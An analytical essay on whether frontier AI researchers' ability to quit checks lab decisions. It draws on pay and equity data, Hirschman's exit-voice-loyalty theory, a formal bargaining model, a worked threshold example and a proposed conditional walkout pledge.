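# Researchers' threat to quit as a check on frontier AI labs

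## What the check is and why labs need their researchers

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, but only a fairly small number of researchers know how to turn that hardware into a better model, and most of them could easily find work at a rival. Some also care a good deal about how their employer behaves. Since 2023 they have signed open letters, argued with executives in public and resigned in protest, and at times the executives have given way. The prospect of losing these researchers is therefore a possible restraint on a lab, alongside regulators, courts and investors.

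Staff have little formal power other than the threat to quit. Anthropic is a useful example because it has had to publish its arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a company files before selling shares to the American public, employees receive a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain limited matters, while an entity belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. That gives real power to staff who agree with the founders, but those who disagree can only argue or leave.

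### What counts as a check

The prospect of staff leaving acts as a check on a lab when it changes a decision that the leadership would otherwise have made. The check can work without anyone leaving, if the lab gives way in time, and a lab can lose forty researchers without changing anything.

The definition also requires judging what a lab's leaders would have done if no researchers had been likely to quit, which is hard to do from outside. In 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, presents this as a sign of the researchers' influence. But her sources close to the companies also say that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Pressure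 from the researchers or from outside might have been enough on its own.

Under this definition, the change need not make AI safer. Researchers who would leave unless the company delays a risky release are exercising a check, and so are researchers who would leave unless it gives them more computing power. This leaves three separate questions: whether the threat changes what the lab does, whether the change makes the lab more or less cautious, and whether the change lasts after the people behind the threat have calmed down, sold their shares or left.

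The effect of researchers' threat to quit is easiest to see in a lab's decisions about money. In June 2025, as Meta hired one OpenAI researcher after another, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that it felt as though someone had broken into the company's home and stolen something, and that executives were reworking pay. *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, by the South Korean journalist 이, recounts the episode. Researchers' ability to leave was a check on OpenAI in the full sense here, though it had nothing to do with how cautious the lab was.

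Accounts differ on which way researchers' leverage pushes labs. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is the view of one unnamed person, though one with money at stake. In Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, top researchers cite access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach as reasons for choosing an employer. A lab that tries to please such researchers may well buy more chips.

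### Few people and many bidders

Nobody has properly counted the people who can build a frontier model. Aaron Sines, who heads AI recruiting at the firm Razoroo, estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can both develop a foundation model (a large general model that serves as the base for products) and put it into service. In Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a headhunter named York estimates that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Both figures are guesses by recruiters, who profit from scarcity. A human-resources employee at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gives something closer to a count, saying that the company had a list of a few hundred names when it began to pursue core researchers in 2024. All of these numbers are small compared with the labs' total staff. Anthropic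 alone had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026.

The group stays small because people learn the work by doing it, and few companies own enough chips for them to practise on. Chinese researchers speak of a model's "recipe", meaning its size, the mix of data, the training route and the tricks that make it work. Papers and code convey only part of this, and tend to leave out which data the team threw away and which experiments failed. One full experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan in computing, sometimes over a hundred million, so a person who can rule out a bad direction in advance may save more than several researchers earn in a year.

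When such a person moves, the old employer loses the knowledge and a competitor gains it. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that employers base their offers on how much they would lose if a rival took the researcher. Colleagues may also follow the researcher. In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered more than $200 million over several years to Ruoming Pang, who ran the team of 50 to 60 people building Apple's foundation models. Pang accepted, and several members of his team followed him. By 이's account, about a dozen key researchers and engineers left Apple's AI organisation that year, and Apple had to appoint a successor to Pang and redraw the team's reporting lines.

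Some of the pay figures are more reliable than others. The best known is the $100 million signing bonus that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering his staff. Altman had an obvious interest in making his rival look reckless. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the number combined different kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, said he had not been given one. But Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the offers were real and thought them cheap for the value the researchers create. Curi, writing in October 2026, puts packages for the most elite researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

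Company accounts give more reliable figures. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent over £87 million on salaries and £168 million on shares for them, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. That is about £2.3 million per person, or $3.1 million as converted in Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), roughly double the previous year's figure. The average includes staff in sales, marketing and government affairs, who presumably earn much less, so the researchers' average must be higher.

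Rivals constantly recruit researchers. Over one year Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to data from the firm People in AI that 宁 cites. In the same data, the median tenure of an Anthropic researcher was 0.8 years, mostly because the company was growing. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, and its pool of researchers grew by about 150% over the year that People in AI measured. In 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on protein structure, left Google for Anthropic. Chinese companies also compete for researchers. If a researcher has offers from OpenAI and Anthropic, ByteDance's model team tries to beat them by 50%, according to a person familiar with the team in World Journal's *這些行業年薪百萬不少見 中國公司更開「高50%」搶人才*. Many researchers still prefer the American labs, partly because they want to work on the most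 advanced models, but a researcher who insists on frontier work can leave one frontier lab only for another.

Researchers' bargaining position may not last. According to 宁, the premium goes to whatever is currently the industry's narrowest bottleneck, so it will move when the bottleneck moves, even if the person stays put. It will also shrink if the big technology companies run short of cash. Some researchers also worry, Axios reports, that AI systems may come to automate the work of improving AI, leaving the people who do that work now with less bargaining power.

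### Shares, options and contracts

Much of this pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Equity vests, meaning the employee earns it in stages, usually over several years. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested part and forfeits the rest. Stock options, a common form of equity, let the holder buy shares at a fixed price and gain whatever the shares are worth above that price. Shares in a private company have no public market, so staff who want cash usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for employees to sell some of their shares. When a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up agreement normally stops insiders from selling for some months.

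On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than holders would have to pay to exercise them, and $50.1 billion of that had vested, according to the company's filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Roughly $48 billion therefore still depended on people staying. The company did not disclose individual holdings, so how this is divided among them is unknown.

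Employees have had to wait longer for cash. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer of about $4.66 billion. OpenAI bought back more, roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in 2026, after tenders of $6.6 billion and $1.5 billion in the two years before. The $7 billion figure comes from unnamed people cited in Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Anthropic then listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings that day. They can sell a further 35% once the company publishes its 2026 results, and the lock-up on most holders runs for up to 180 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has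 pared gains since* (2026).

Researchers' pay can either weaken or strengthen their threat to quit. Unvested equity makes leaving more expensive, though Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers have obtained favourable vesting schedules, which presumably reduce that cost. Savings make it easier to quit on principle. Researchers who still hold shares have a reason to dislike anything that would hurt the share price, and stopping work on a model for safety reasons could hurt it badly. Anthropic's leadership seems aware of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about recruits who come for the money (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Interviewers there ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to Free Press Journal's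 *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. One candidate admitted in an anonymous, unverified post that they would not be happy.

Contracts also affect researchers' threat to quit. A noncompete bars a former employee from working for a rival for a set period, though California, where most of the big American labs have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce such clauses. Noncompetes are one kind of mobility restriction, meaning any rule or contract that makes it harder to move to another employer. Others include paid leave that an employee must serve before starting a new job and agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff. A nondisparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company.

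### Who has little to threaten with

Highly paid employees can still have little leverage. In the Chinese labs that Wallstreetcn describes, a handful of people on each model team earn over 100 million yuan a year, and a large company may have 10 to 20 people above 10 million. The biggest group is ordinary algorithm researchers, who earn 2 to 3 million yuan, and below them are doctoral interns, who earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. These last two groups are very well paid for people starting their careers, but a company can replace any one of them fairly easily, and that person may not find the same wage elsewhere. A junior researcher who threatens to quit alone therefore risks more than the lab does, as do most people in sales or policy. These employees gain leverage mainly by acting together or alongside someone the lab cannot spare.

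Visas weaken the position of another group. The H-1B, the usual American work visa for skilled foreigners, ties its holder to a sponsoring employer, and a holder who leaves a job has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. This matters little to a star researcher with an offer from a rival, because the rival handles the paperwork. It matters more to someone who wants to resign before looking for another job, or to speak out and take time off, so the rule discourages leaving over conscience more than moving to a competitor. Many people may be in this position: World Journal cites a Carnegie China study which found that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that the United States gained a net 2,145 AI researchers in 2025. The study did not report how many of them hold such visas.

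Some employees' wealth consists of shares they cannot yet sell. They may be millionaires on paper and still need their salary, and those with options may have to pay the exercise price and tax before they own any shares. They can also lose out when colleagues leave. 宁 points out that when a large company hires a start-up's leading researchers instead of buying the start-up, the options of the ordinary staff who remain can become worthless.

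### Kinds of evidence

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond to a failing organisation by leaving, protesting or staying loyal. His argument helps explain why departures sometimes strengthen protest and sometimes weaken it. A simple model of a threat can show when an employer ought to believe one. Both theories help identify what to look for, but neither can establish that any lab has changed course.

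In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman. The speed of the outcome makes this the best single test of whether such a threat can change a lab's decisions, though it is a poor guide to whether the threat makes a lab more cautious. The 2024 dispute over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign is relevant to how contracts can make it more costly to leave and to speak afterwards. Resignations and staff campaigns up to late 2026 are more numerous and more varied in motive, but in most of them several pressures acted on the company at once, and the accounts come largely from people who took a side.

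Statistical studies of other industries are better at separating causes. When a change in the law makes it easier or harder to switch employers, economists can compare the workers and firms it affected with those it did not. But these studies mostly measure wages, job moves and invention, so applying their results to a lab's decisions about dangerous models requires further argument.

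## Hirschman's argument about leaving, protesting and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman wanted to explain why badly run organisations so often stay badly run. He assumed that every firm, agency or party sometimes performs below its best, and that managers can fix many of these lapses if they notice early and have a reason to act. The people who depend on the organisation can give them that reason in two ways. They can stop buying, drop their membership or resign, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can try to change things by complaining to the managers, appealing to their superiors or protesting in public, which he called voice.

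Economists in Hirschman's day understood exit and thought little of voice. Milton Friedman, arguing for vouchers that would let parents move their children between schools, had dismissed voice as "cumbrous political channels". Political scientists studied protest and lobbying closely, but tended to assume that anyone who did neither had accepted the situation. Hirschman thought that exit and voice could each help an organisation recover, that each could fail, and that the availability of one affected how people used the other.

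Hirschman wrote mostly about customers and members, but most of his argument also applies to researchers. The difference is that a lab loses some of its ability to build the next model when researchers leave, rather than losing sales at once, as a shop does when its customers leave.

### How each response fails

Exit works by cutting a firm's revenue as customers leave, which prompts its managers to look for the cause. Hirschman pointed out that this requires some customers to leave quickly, to warn the managers, and others to leave slowly, so that the firm still has the money and time to respond. If everyone leaves quickly, the firm goes bankrupt before it can respond. In *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, Labaree (2021) makes the same point about schools and adds that people who find it hard to leave are more likely to stay and fight.

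Competition can also hide the warning when several firms are about equally bad. Their unhappy customers move from one to another, so each firm gains roughly as many as it loses and no manager sees a drop in sales. Researchers may circulate among labs in the same way. Meta's hires and losses of research scientists nearly cancelled out over a year, and an executive who watched only the total would see little wrong. On Hirschman's reasoning, a steady flow of departures should change a lab very little unless the people who leave are hard to replace.

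Executives also learn little from exit about its cause. A researcher who leaves over safety and one who leaves for a larger salary look the same in the staff figures, so executives have to guess the reason and will probably choose the easiest remedy. When Meta was hiring from OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI's executives reworked pay. That was sensible in this case, but executives who did the same when people left over safety would spend a lot of money without changing anything those people cared about.

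Voice, Hirschman's term for protest, lets a researcher explain an objection exactly, which leaving does not. But a memo against a release date takes effort to write, its author may suffer for it, and it gives the leadership no particular reason to act. Hirschman regarded voice as an art that people have to work out anew each time, whereas leaving is a single decision that needs no one's cooperation. On this account, even a well-argued memo will fail if the leadership believes its author will stay regardless.

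### Why those who care most may leave first

Hirschman argued that the possibility of leaving helps make complaints effective, because managers listen to people they might lose, even if nobody threatens aloud to quit. He also argued that people who can easily leave have less reason to take the trouble to complain. The tension between these two effects is the book's most useful idea for understanding labs.

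Labaree traces the idea to a consulting job in which Hirschman found that Nigeria's railways had become less efficient as they began to face competition from lorries, though competition should have made them more efficient. Lorries were carrying goods such as groundnuts hundreds of miles to the ports alongside a railway built for that traffic. Hirschman's explanation was that the shippers who minded bad service most, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, so the railway's managers no longer had to face them. The managers also suffered little from the lost revenue, since the government covered the railway's deficits. If the railway had had no competitor, its managers might have had to listen to those shippers.

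Hirschman also used state schools as an example. When a school declines, the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools. Losing pupils may worry the school's managers a little, but the school also loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it.

In Hirschman's argument, the people who care most about quality leave first only if they have somewhere better to go. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, they leave last, after the people who are indifferent to quality. So a researcher who wants more caution and believes a rival lab is more careful would be expected to leave early, depriving the old lab of a critic. If the same researcher believes their own lab is the most careful one available, they would be expected to stay and argue while colleagues with other priorities leave for money or computing power.

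The labs that worry safety-minded researchers most should therefore end up with the fewest internal critics, because those researchers have left. The lab with the best reputation should have plenty of critics, but their threat to leave over safety is weak because any other frontier lab would be worse by their own standards. That threat would be stronger if they were willing to leave frontier work altogether for a university, a government institute or a non-profit.

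### Loyalty and the threat to leave

Voice has time to work only if something keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment. Hirschman called this loyalty, meaning an attachment that includes some hope of influence. A loyal member puts up with a bad period because they expect that they, or somebody else, can put things right. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it looks least rational, when two organisations are so alike that a dissatisfied member could switch very easily. Even a mild preference for one of them can then keep critics there long enough to be heard. Several frontier labs offer similar work for similar pay, so a researcher who feels some attachment to one of them should spend longer arguing there than one would expect from the job market alone.

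Loyalty also strengthens the threat to leave. A person who threatens to leave, instead of just leaving, usually wants to stay and is giving managers a chance to prevent the departure. If managers know that the person is devoted to the organisation, they can infer from the threat that something is seriously wrong, and they can expect a concession to keep the person. They have less to gain by conceding to a researcher who changes employer every year, who may leave for the next good offer anyway. The theory therefore predicts that a lab's leaders will be more alarmed by a threat from a long-serving colleague who believes in the company than by the same threat from a recent recruit.

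Too much loyalty weakens the threat to leave, because leaders can ignore someone they are sure will never go. Hirschman's loyal member has to remain capable of disloyalty, and their bargaining power comes from the leaders' uncertainty about when they would leave. The simple model of a credible threat covers how what each side would lose makes such a threat believable.

### When leaving does not end the harm

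A customer who stops buying bad bread no longer has to eat it, but people cannot fully leave an organisation whose products affect everyone. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people taught at the state school. Officials who resign from a wartime government still live in a country at war. Hirschman observed that such members go on caring about the organisation's conduct afterwards, and weigh the decision to leave differently from customers.

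The first effect is that people stay. If their leaving would make the organisation worse, and they suffer when it gets worse, they have a reason to stay even though they dislike it. Decline usually makes unhappy members more likely to leave, but when the possible harm is very large, the worse the organisation becomes, the more they feel they must stay to prevent something even worse. Each month they stay also makes it harder to explain why they should leave now. Hirschman did not think this reasoning was always false, but he pointed out that it suits opportunists very well, because they can keep a good position and regard doing so as a sacrifice.

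Many researchers regard advanced AI as capable of harming everyone, so Hirschman's argument fits them closely. A researcher who resigns because they fear what their lab is building will still have to live with the result. The theory predicts that such researchers will stay longer than their opinions suggest, and that alarming news may strengthen their resolve to stay. It also predicts that they will struggle to judge their own motives, because their salary and unvested shares also give them reasons to stay. People at the labs disagree about whether quitting or staying does more good, and their arguments often follow these lines.

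Hirschman's main example was the senior officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign in public protest. According to James Thomson, who had served in that administration, colleagues turned one of the doubters, under secretary of state George Ball, into a resident devil's advocate. Ball made his case at meetings, everyone could feel that they had heard the other side, and the policy continued. He left in 1966 without a public protest. Hirschman argued that a dissenter who accepts such a role gives up in advance the strongest weapon available, the threat to resign and say why. Colleagues can predict what the dissenter will say and discount it.

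For an organisation of this kind, Hirschman took leaving to mean resigning under protest and then opposing the organisation from outside, so the choice is between voice inside and voice outside. An official who leaves quietly, citing family or health, uses neither. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher whom a lab's executives invite to object at every launch meeting. The researcher's objections will probably carry less weight as they become routine, unless the executives believe that the researcher will one day resign and explain the reasons publicly. If the researcher leaves without explanation, the lab loses an internal critic and the public doesn't learn what the objections were.

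### Later tests and models

Scholars quickly adopted Hirschman's terms but had trouble testing his claims. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a review of thirty years of work, Dowding and colleagues (2000) called the results "somewhat disappointing" given how perceptive the original idea was. They blamed the scheme for being too simple and grouping very different actions under one word, and argued that scholars had to separate the kinds of exit and voice before they could test anything. At a lab, for example, moving to a rival, retiring on savings and resigning in protest are all exit, but they should affect the leadership quite differently.

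A 1988 study by the psychologist Caryl Rusbult and colleagues is in tension with Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railways. It examined how employees respond when a job gets worse, and added a response that Hirschman had left out, neglect, in which the employee stays but lets the work slide. The psychologists expected people with good alternatives to leave or speak up, and people with poor alternatives to wait or give up. Their results generally supported the link between good alternatives and speaking up, which probably exists because an employee with another job within reach can risk annoying the boss. Researchers with several offers should then be more outspoken than colleagues on tied visas, whereas Hirschman's argument implies that they will not bother to complain. The difference is partly due to how much effort complaining takes. Raising a problem with a manager takes an hour, while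 the railway's customers would have had to mount a sustained campaign.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, rebuilt Hirschman's framework as a formal game meant to capture what lobbying, protest, elections and conflict have in common. Blattman (2017) outlines how the game opens in a set of lecture slides, *Society*. A state can take something from its citizens, who then leave, protest or put up with it. If they protest, the state can give way or ignore them, and citizens it ignores must choose again between leaving and putting up with it.

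The last choice determines the earlier ones. A state has no reason to give way if it expects its citizens to stay or can do without them. Protest works only where the citizens would leave and the state needs them, and a state that knows this has nothing to gain by taking anything from them in the first place. The citizens with the most power may therefore never need to protest. If a lab's best-known researchers are silent about a decision, they may have no influence, or the leadership may have shaped the decision to suit them before announcing it.

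Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, examined when people will organise. In his model, a leadership and a group of identical members disagree about a policy. The total at stake is 1, and the members' share of it is higher the closer the policy is to what they want. If the members leave, they get an amount *m* and the leaders get an amount *b*. These add up to less than 1, so the two sides together lose something when the members leave. The members can also give up an amount *w* to organise themselves.

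Members who have not organised can only accept or refuse what the leaders offer, so the leaders offer just enough to keep them, which is *m*. If the members organise, they can bargain. Each side then gets what it would have if the members left, plus half of the remainder, 1 − *m* − *b*, which gives the members (1 + *m* − *b*)/2. Organising therefore gains them (1 − *m* − *b*)/2, and they organise if this is greater than *w*.

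This calculation yields both of Hirschman's claims. A better outside option (a higher *m*) gets organised members a better deal, so exit strengthens voice. But it also shrinks the amount left to divide, so organised members gain only half of any improvement in *m*, while unorganised members gain all of it. Better prospects elsewhere thus make organising less worthwhile. Members may complain less and still get more of what they want, because the leaders have to make a better offer whether or not members organise. Gehlbach therefore separates voice from influence and treats the policy as the outcome to watch, since nobody actually leaves in his model.

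The model also includes the damage that leaving does to the leaders, which Hirschman had not stressed. The lower *b* is, the more the members gain by organising. At the railways *b* was high because the treasury paid for the losses, so customers had little to gain from a campaign. Gehlbach gives a similar explanation for why Russian workers in the 1990s often accepted long wage delays quietly. Many of them worked for employers that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from losing staff. A rival's generous offer to a top researcher at a frontier lab raises *m*, but it also lowers *b*, because the rival would gain what the researcher knows. If the harm to the old lab is greater than the researcher's gain, the offer makes organising more worthwhile, and the drain that Hirschman described should not occur.

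Loyalty can work in two ways. It may act as what Gehlbach calls an exit tax, making it more painful to leave. This lowers *m* and may push the members to organise, but it leaves them worse off because the leaders can keep them with a poorer offer. Loyalty may instead act as a voice subsidy, a sense of duty to fight for the organisation, which lowers *w* and can benefit the members. Unvested equity resembles the exit tax, since it gives a lab's staff a reason to stay and argue but also gives the leadership a reason to concede less when they do.

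Leaders can also try to change these quantities. In the model, they always want to make organising harder, because they do better when members are not organised. Making it harder to leave has mixed effects for them, since they can offer members less but members become more likely to organise. A lab's leadership may therefore be content to let a persistent critic leave while trying to stop that person from speaking afterwards, which is the combination at issue in OpenAI's leaving agreements.

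East Germany did something similar for decades. The government kept protest risky and encouraged some of its most outspoken opponents to move to West Germany. Even after it built the Berlin Wall, at least 10,000 people left each year. Then in 1989 Hungary opened its border with the West and tens of thousands left, while those who stayed protested in the streets in large numbers. Hirschman was puzzled that leaving and protesting, which had undermined each other for forty years, now grew together.

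Gehlbach offers several explanations. Protest had become less dangerous, because the Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland or Hungary. The new East German leaders minded the exodus more than the old ones had. The departures may also have shown people at home how many others were unhappy, or how weak the government had become. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim, whose study he cites, found that protest in East German districts increased with emigration where few people were leaving, but decreased with further emigration where many were. If labs work the same way, a few well-known resignations should encourage remaining colleagues to speak up, but a mass departure should leave too few people to do so.

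The model's main weakness, which Gehlbach acknowledges, is that it assumes all the members want the same thing. In a lab, some researchers would leave unless the company slowed down, and others would leave if it did. He notes that when members differ, leaders may prefer to let some of them go, perhaps the ones most likely to complain, and that much depends on whether leaders can make different offers to different people. A lab can offer each researcher different pay, job titles and computing time, but its decision to release a model applies to all of them. Researchers who bargain alone will therefore probably get things for themselves, while a demand about the release date needs many of them to make it together, and the leadership will weigh it against the loss of colleagues who would leave if it agreed.

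## When a threat to quit is credible

A researcher's threat to quit is credible when the lab's leaders believe the researcher would go through with it. They have good reason to believe it if the researcher would gain more than they lose by leaving. Even then, the leaders may not give way if they think changing the decision would be worse for the lab than losing the researchers who threaten to quit. A small model shows how the two calculations fit together. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for a real lab.

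### A release and forty objectors

Suppose releasing a model early is worth $500 million to a lab, and each researcher who quits in response costs it $20 million through delayed work, the search for a replacement and the knowledge a rival gains. Losing 25 researchers would cancel out the $500 million, so the lab would delay the release only if it expected more than 25 to quit.

Suppose forty researchers object to a lab's plan. If the lab went ahead, the most determined would give up $10 million rather than stay, the least determined would give up almost nothing, and the rest would be spread evenly between them. Leaving costs each of them the same amount, made up of unvested shares, lost pay between jobs and any drop in salary afterwards. A researcher leaves if they are willing to give up more than this.

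If leaving costs each researcher $2 million, 32 of the forty would quit. The lab would lose $640 million to gain $500 million, so it gives way and nobody has to leave. If leaving costs $5 million, only 20 would quit. The lab would lose $400 million to gain $500 million, so it goes ahead. The 20 researchers mean what they say and the leaders believe them, but there are too few of them to change the lab's decision.

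The break-even point lies between the two. Four more people stay for every extra $1 million that leaving costs them, so at a cost of *c* million dollars the number who leave is 40 − 4*c*. This equals 25 when *c* is 3.75, so the threat works below $3.75 million and the lab proceeds above it. At $3.5 million 26 people would leave and at $4 million only 24 would, so a difference of half a million dollars per person settles a decision worth $500 million. A real researcher's cost of leaving could easily change by that much depending on whether a block of shares has vested.

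The lab's leaders cannot see how much each person would give up, so they have to guess. Suppose leaving costs $2 million and the leaders think that even the most determined objector would sacrifice only $5 million. They then expect 24 departures, go ahead, and lose 32 people and $640 million, which leaves them $140 million worse off than if they had given way. Each person who leaves also loses $2 million. Even people who would never leave have a reason to sound determined, so the leaders are right to discount what objectors say. Objectors would do better to prove their resolve beforehand, for instance by obtaining another offer or turning down a retention award.

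The lab can also pay people to stay. If it promised each of the forty $8 million that they would forfeit by leaving, the cost of leaving would rise to $10 million and nobody would go. The lab would spend $320 million and still come out $180 million ahead. But the offer would also give other researchers a reason to object, making it hard to tell who the original objectors are. If 200 people claimed the payment, it would cost $1.6 billion, and the lab would do better to drop the early release.

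People who have not yet joined a lab risk less by applying pressure, because they have no shares there to lose. Dario Amodei has written that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, which would lead the rival to overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his company improves its competitors.

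### Why a noncompete weakens the threat twice

A noncompete raises the cost of quitting because it keeps researchers away from the work they do best for months or years. If it raises that cost from $2 million to $5 million, the number who would quit falls from 32 to 20 and the lab releases the model early.

The clause also reduces what the lab loses. Part of the $20 million was the harm done when a rival learns what the researcher knows, and much of that knowledge will be out of date by the time the researcher can work for the rival. Suppose this lowers the lab's loss per departure by $8 million, to $12 million. The lab would then have to lose 42 people before its losses exceeded $500 million, and only 40 object. Even if leaving cost them nothing and all 40 quit, the lab would lose $480 million and still come out ahead.

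| Cost of leaving, per person | Lab's loss per departure | Number who would leave | Lab's total loss | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $20m | 32 | $640m | gives way |
| $3.75m | $20m | 25 | $500m | break-even |
| $5m | $20m | 20 | $400m | goes ahead |
| $5m | $12m | 20 | $240m | goes ahead |
| $0 | $12m | 40 | $480m | goes ahead |

If forty researchers object, their threat cannot work once each departure costs the lab less than $12.5 million, however determined they are. A lab could therefore defeat the threat by making sure that no rival benefits from the departures, without making it any more painful for researchers to leave. Whether a noncompete could achieve this depends on whether courts would enforce it.

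When researchers give up frontier work on principle and move to a university or a charity, the lab loses $12 million instead of $20 million, because no rival gains from their departure. Their threat to quit may be easier to believe, but it gives them less leverage. They could make up the difference by resigning publicly, if they were free to speak and their reasons alarmed regulators, customers or future recruits.

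### Why each person waits for the others

So far the model has treated each objector's decision as independent of everyone else's. That is right for people who could not in good conscience stay. Many others would give up $2 million to stop the release, but not if it would go ahead anyway. One departure costs the lab $20 million, which is not enough to stop a $500 million release, and leaves the person who quit $2 million poorer. So each researcher waits to see whether others will go. If all forty do this, nobody leaves, even though 32 of them would be willing to leave as part of a group large enough to stop the release.

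A researcher who expects the others to act may also be tempted to stay behind. If 31 colleagues are certain to leave and that is enough to make the lab give way, a thirty-second can keep the job and still enjoy the result. Objectors can overcome both problems if each promises to act only when enough others have promised too, and everyone can see the count. OpenAI's staff did this with their letter of November 2023, and unions do it with strike ballots.

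A similar problem exists between labs. Researchers who stop a release at one lab may only give another lab the lead, so some who want the whole industry to slow down see little use in slowing their own employer. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

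*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed a way to solve both problems at once. Researchers would sign a conditional pledge. If at least *N* employees at every frontier lab signed it, each signatory would stop, for at least *K* months, working on making models more capable. The post left both numbers open. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The idea came partly from synthetic biologists who had agreed to halt their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

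Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless enough people signed. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab without naming the labs. Signing would therefore carry very little risk until the pledge took effect, and by then each signatory would know that many others were stopping too. The proposer first wanted to survey lab employees on whether they would sign any version and what would prevent them.

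The proposer listed several practical obstacles. Organisers would have to reach enough employees and check their employment without alerting the labs, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, which would require a university or similar partner. Signatories who changed jobs would have to withdraw their pledges. People might refuse to sign because they could lose their jobs, savings or visas, because they thought their own work harmless, or because they doubted that the pledge would achieve anything. Researchers in China might also attract the government's attention, and the proposer's list of labs included Alibaba and DeepSeek.

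Anonymity is probably a serious problem. In July 2026 employees of frontier labs published a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development (Fortune 2026). It did not commit anyone to stop work. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories made on 28 July, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. If almost a quarter of the signatories would not put their names to a request, it may be hard to find many who would let a website hold evidence that they had promised to quit.

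One reader of the proposal replied that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it very little. The reader also estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need the help of staff at xAI. The proposer answered that most people still thought the labs needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might soon have little effect. They also agreed that the second-tier labs were close behind, and noted that the pledge already covered Meta and xAI.

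The proposal's main attraction is that staff at every lab must sign, which reassures signatories that they will not simply be helping a competitor. This requirement is also its main weakness, because too few signatories at one lab would prevent any stoppage. If *N* were 26 and six labs each had forty signatories while the seventh had ten, nobody would stop work. A simultaneous stoppage would also put less pressure on each lab than a walkout at that lab alone, because no lab would fall behind its rivals. It would work better as a pause in the labs' work and a warning to governments than as a way to force concessions from any one company.

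The proposer thought the public tallies would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, since they would show how many researchers were prepared to make a sacrifice. This seems too hopeful, because signing requires little sacrifice while the total is far from the threshold, and nothing in the proposal would compel signatories to keep their promise once it was reached. Publishing their names at that point would put some pressure on them, but a lab's leaders would have good reason to doubt that all of them would walk out.

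### Staff who want speed or money

The calculation is the same whatever the researchers want. If forty people would leave unless the lab released a model sooner or bought more chips, the threshold would still be 25 people.

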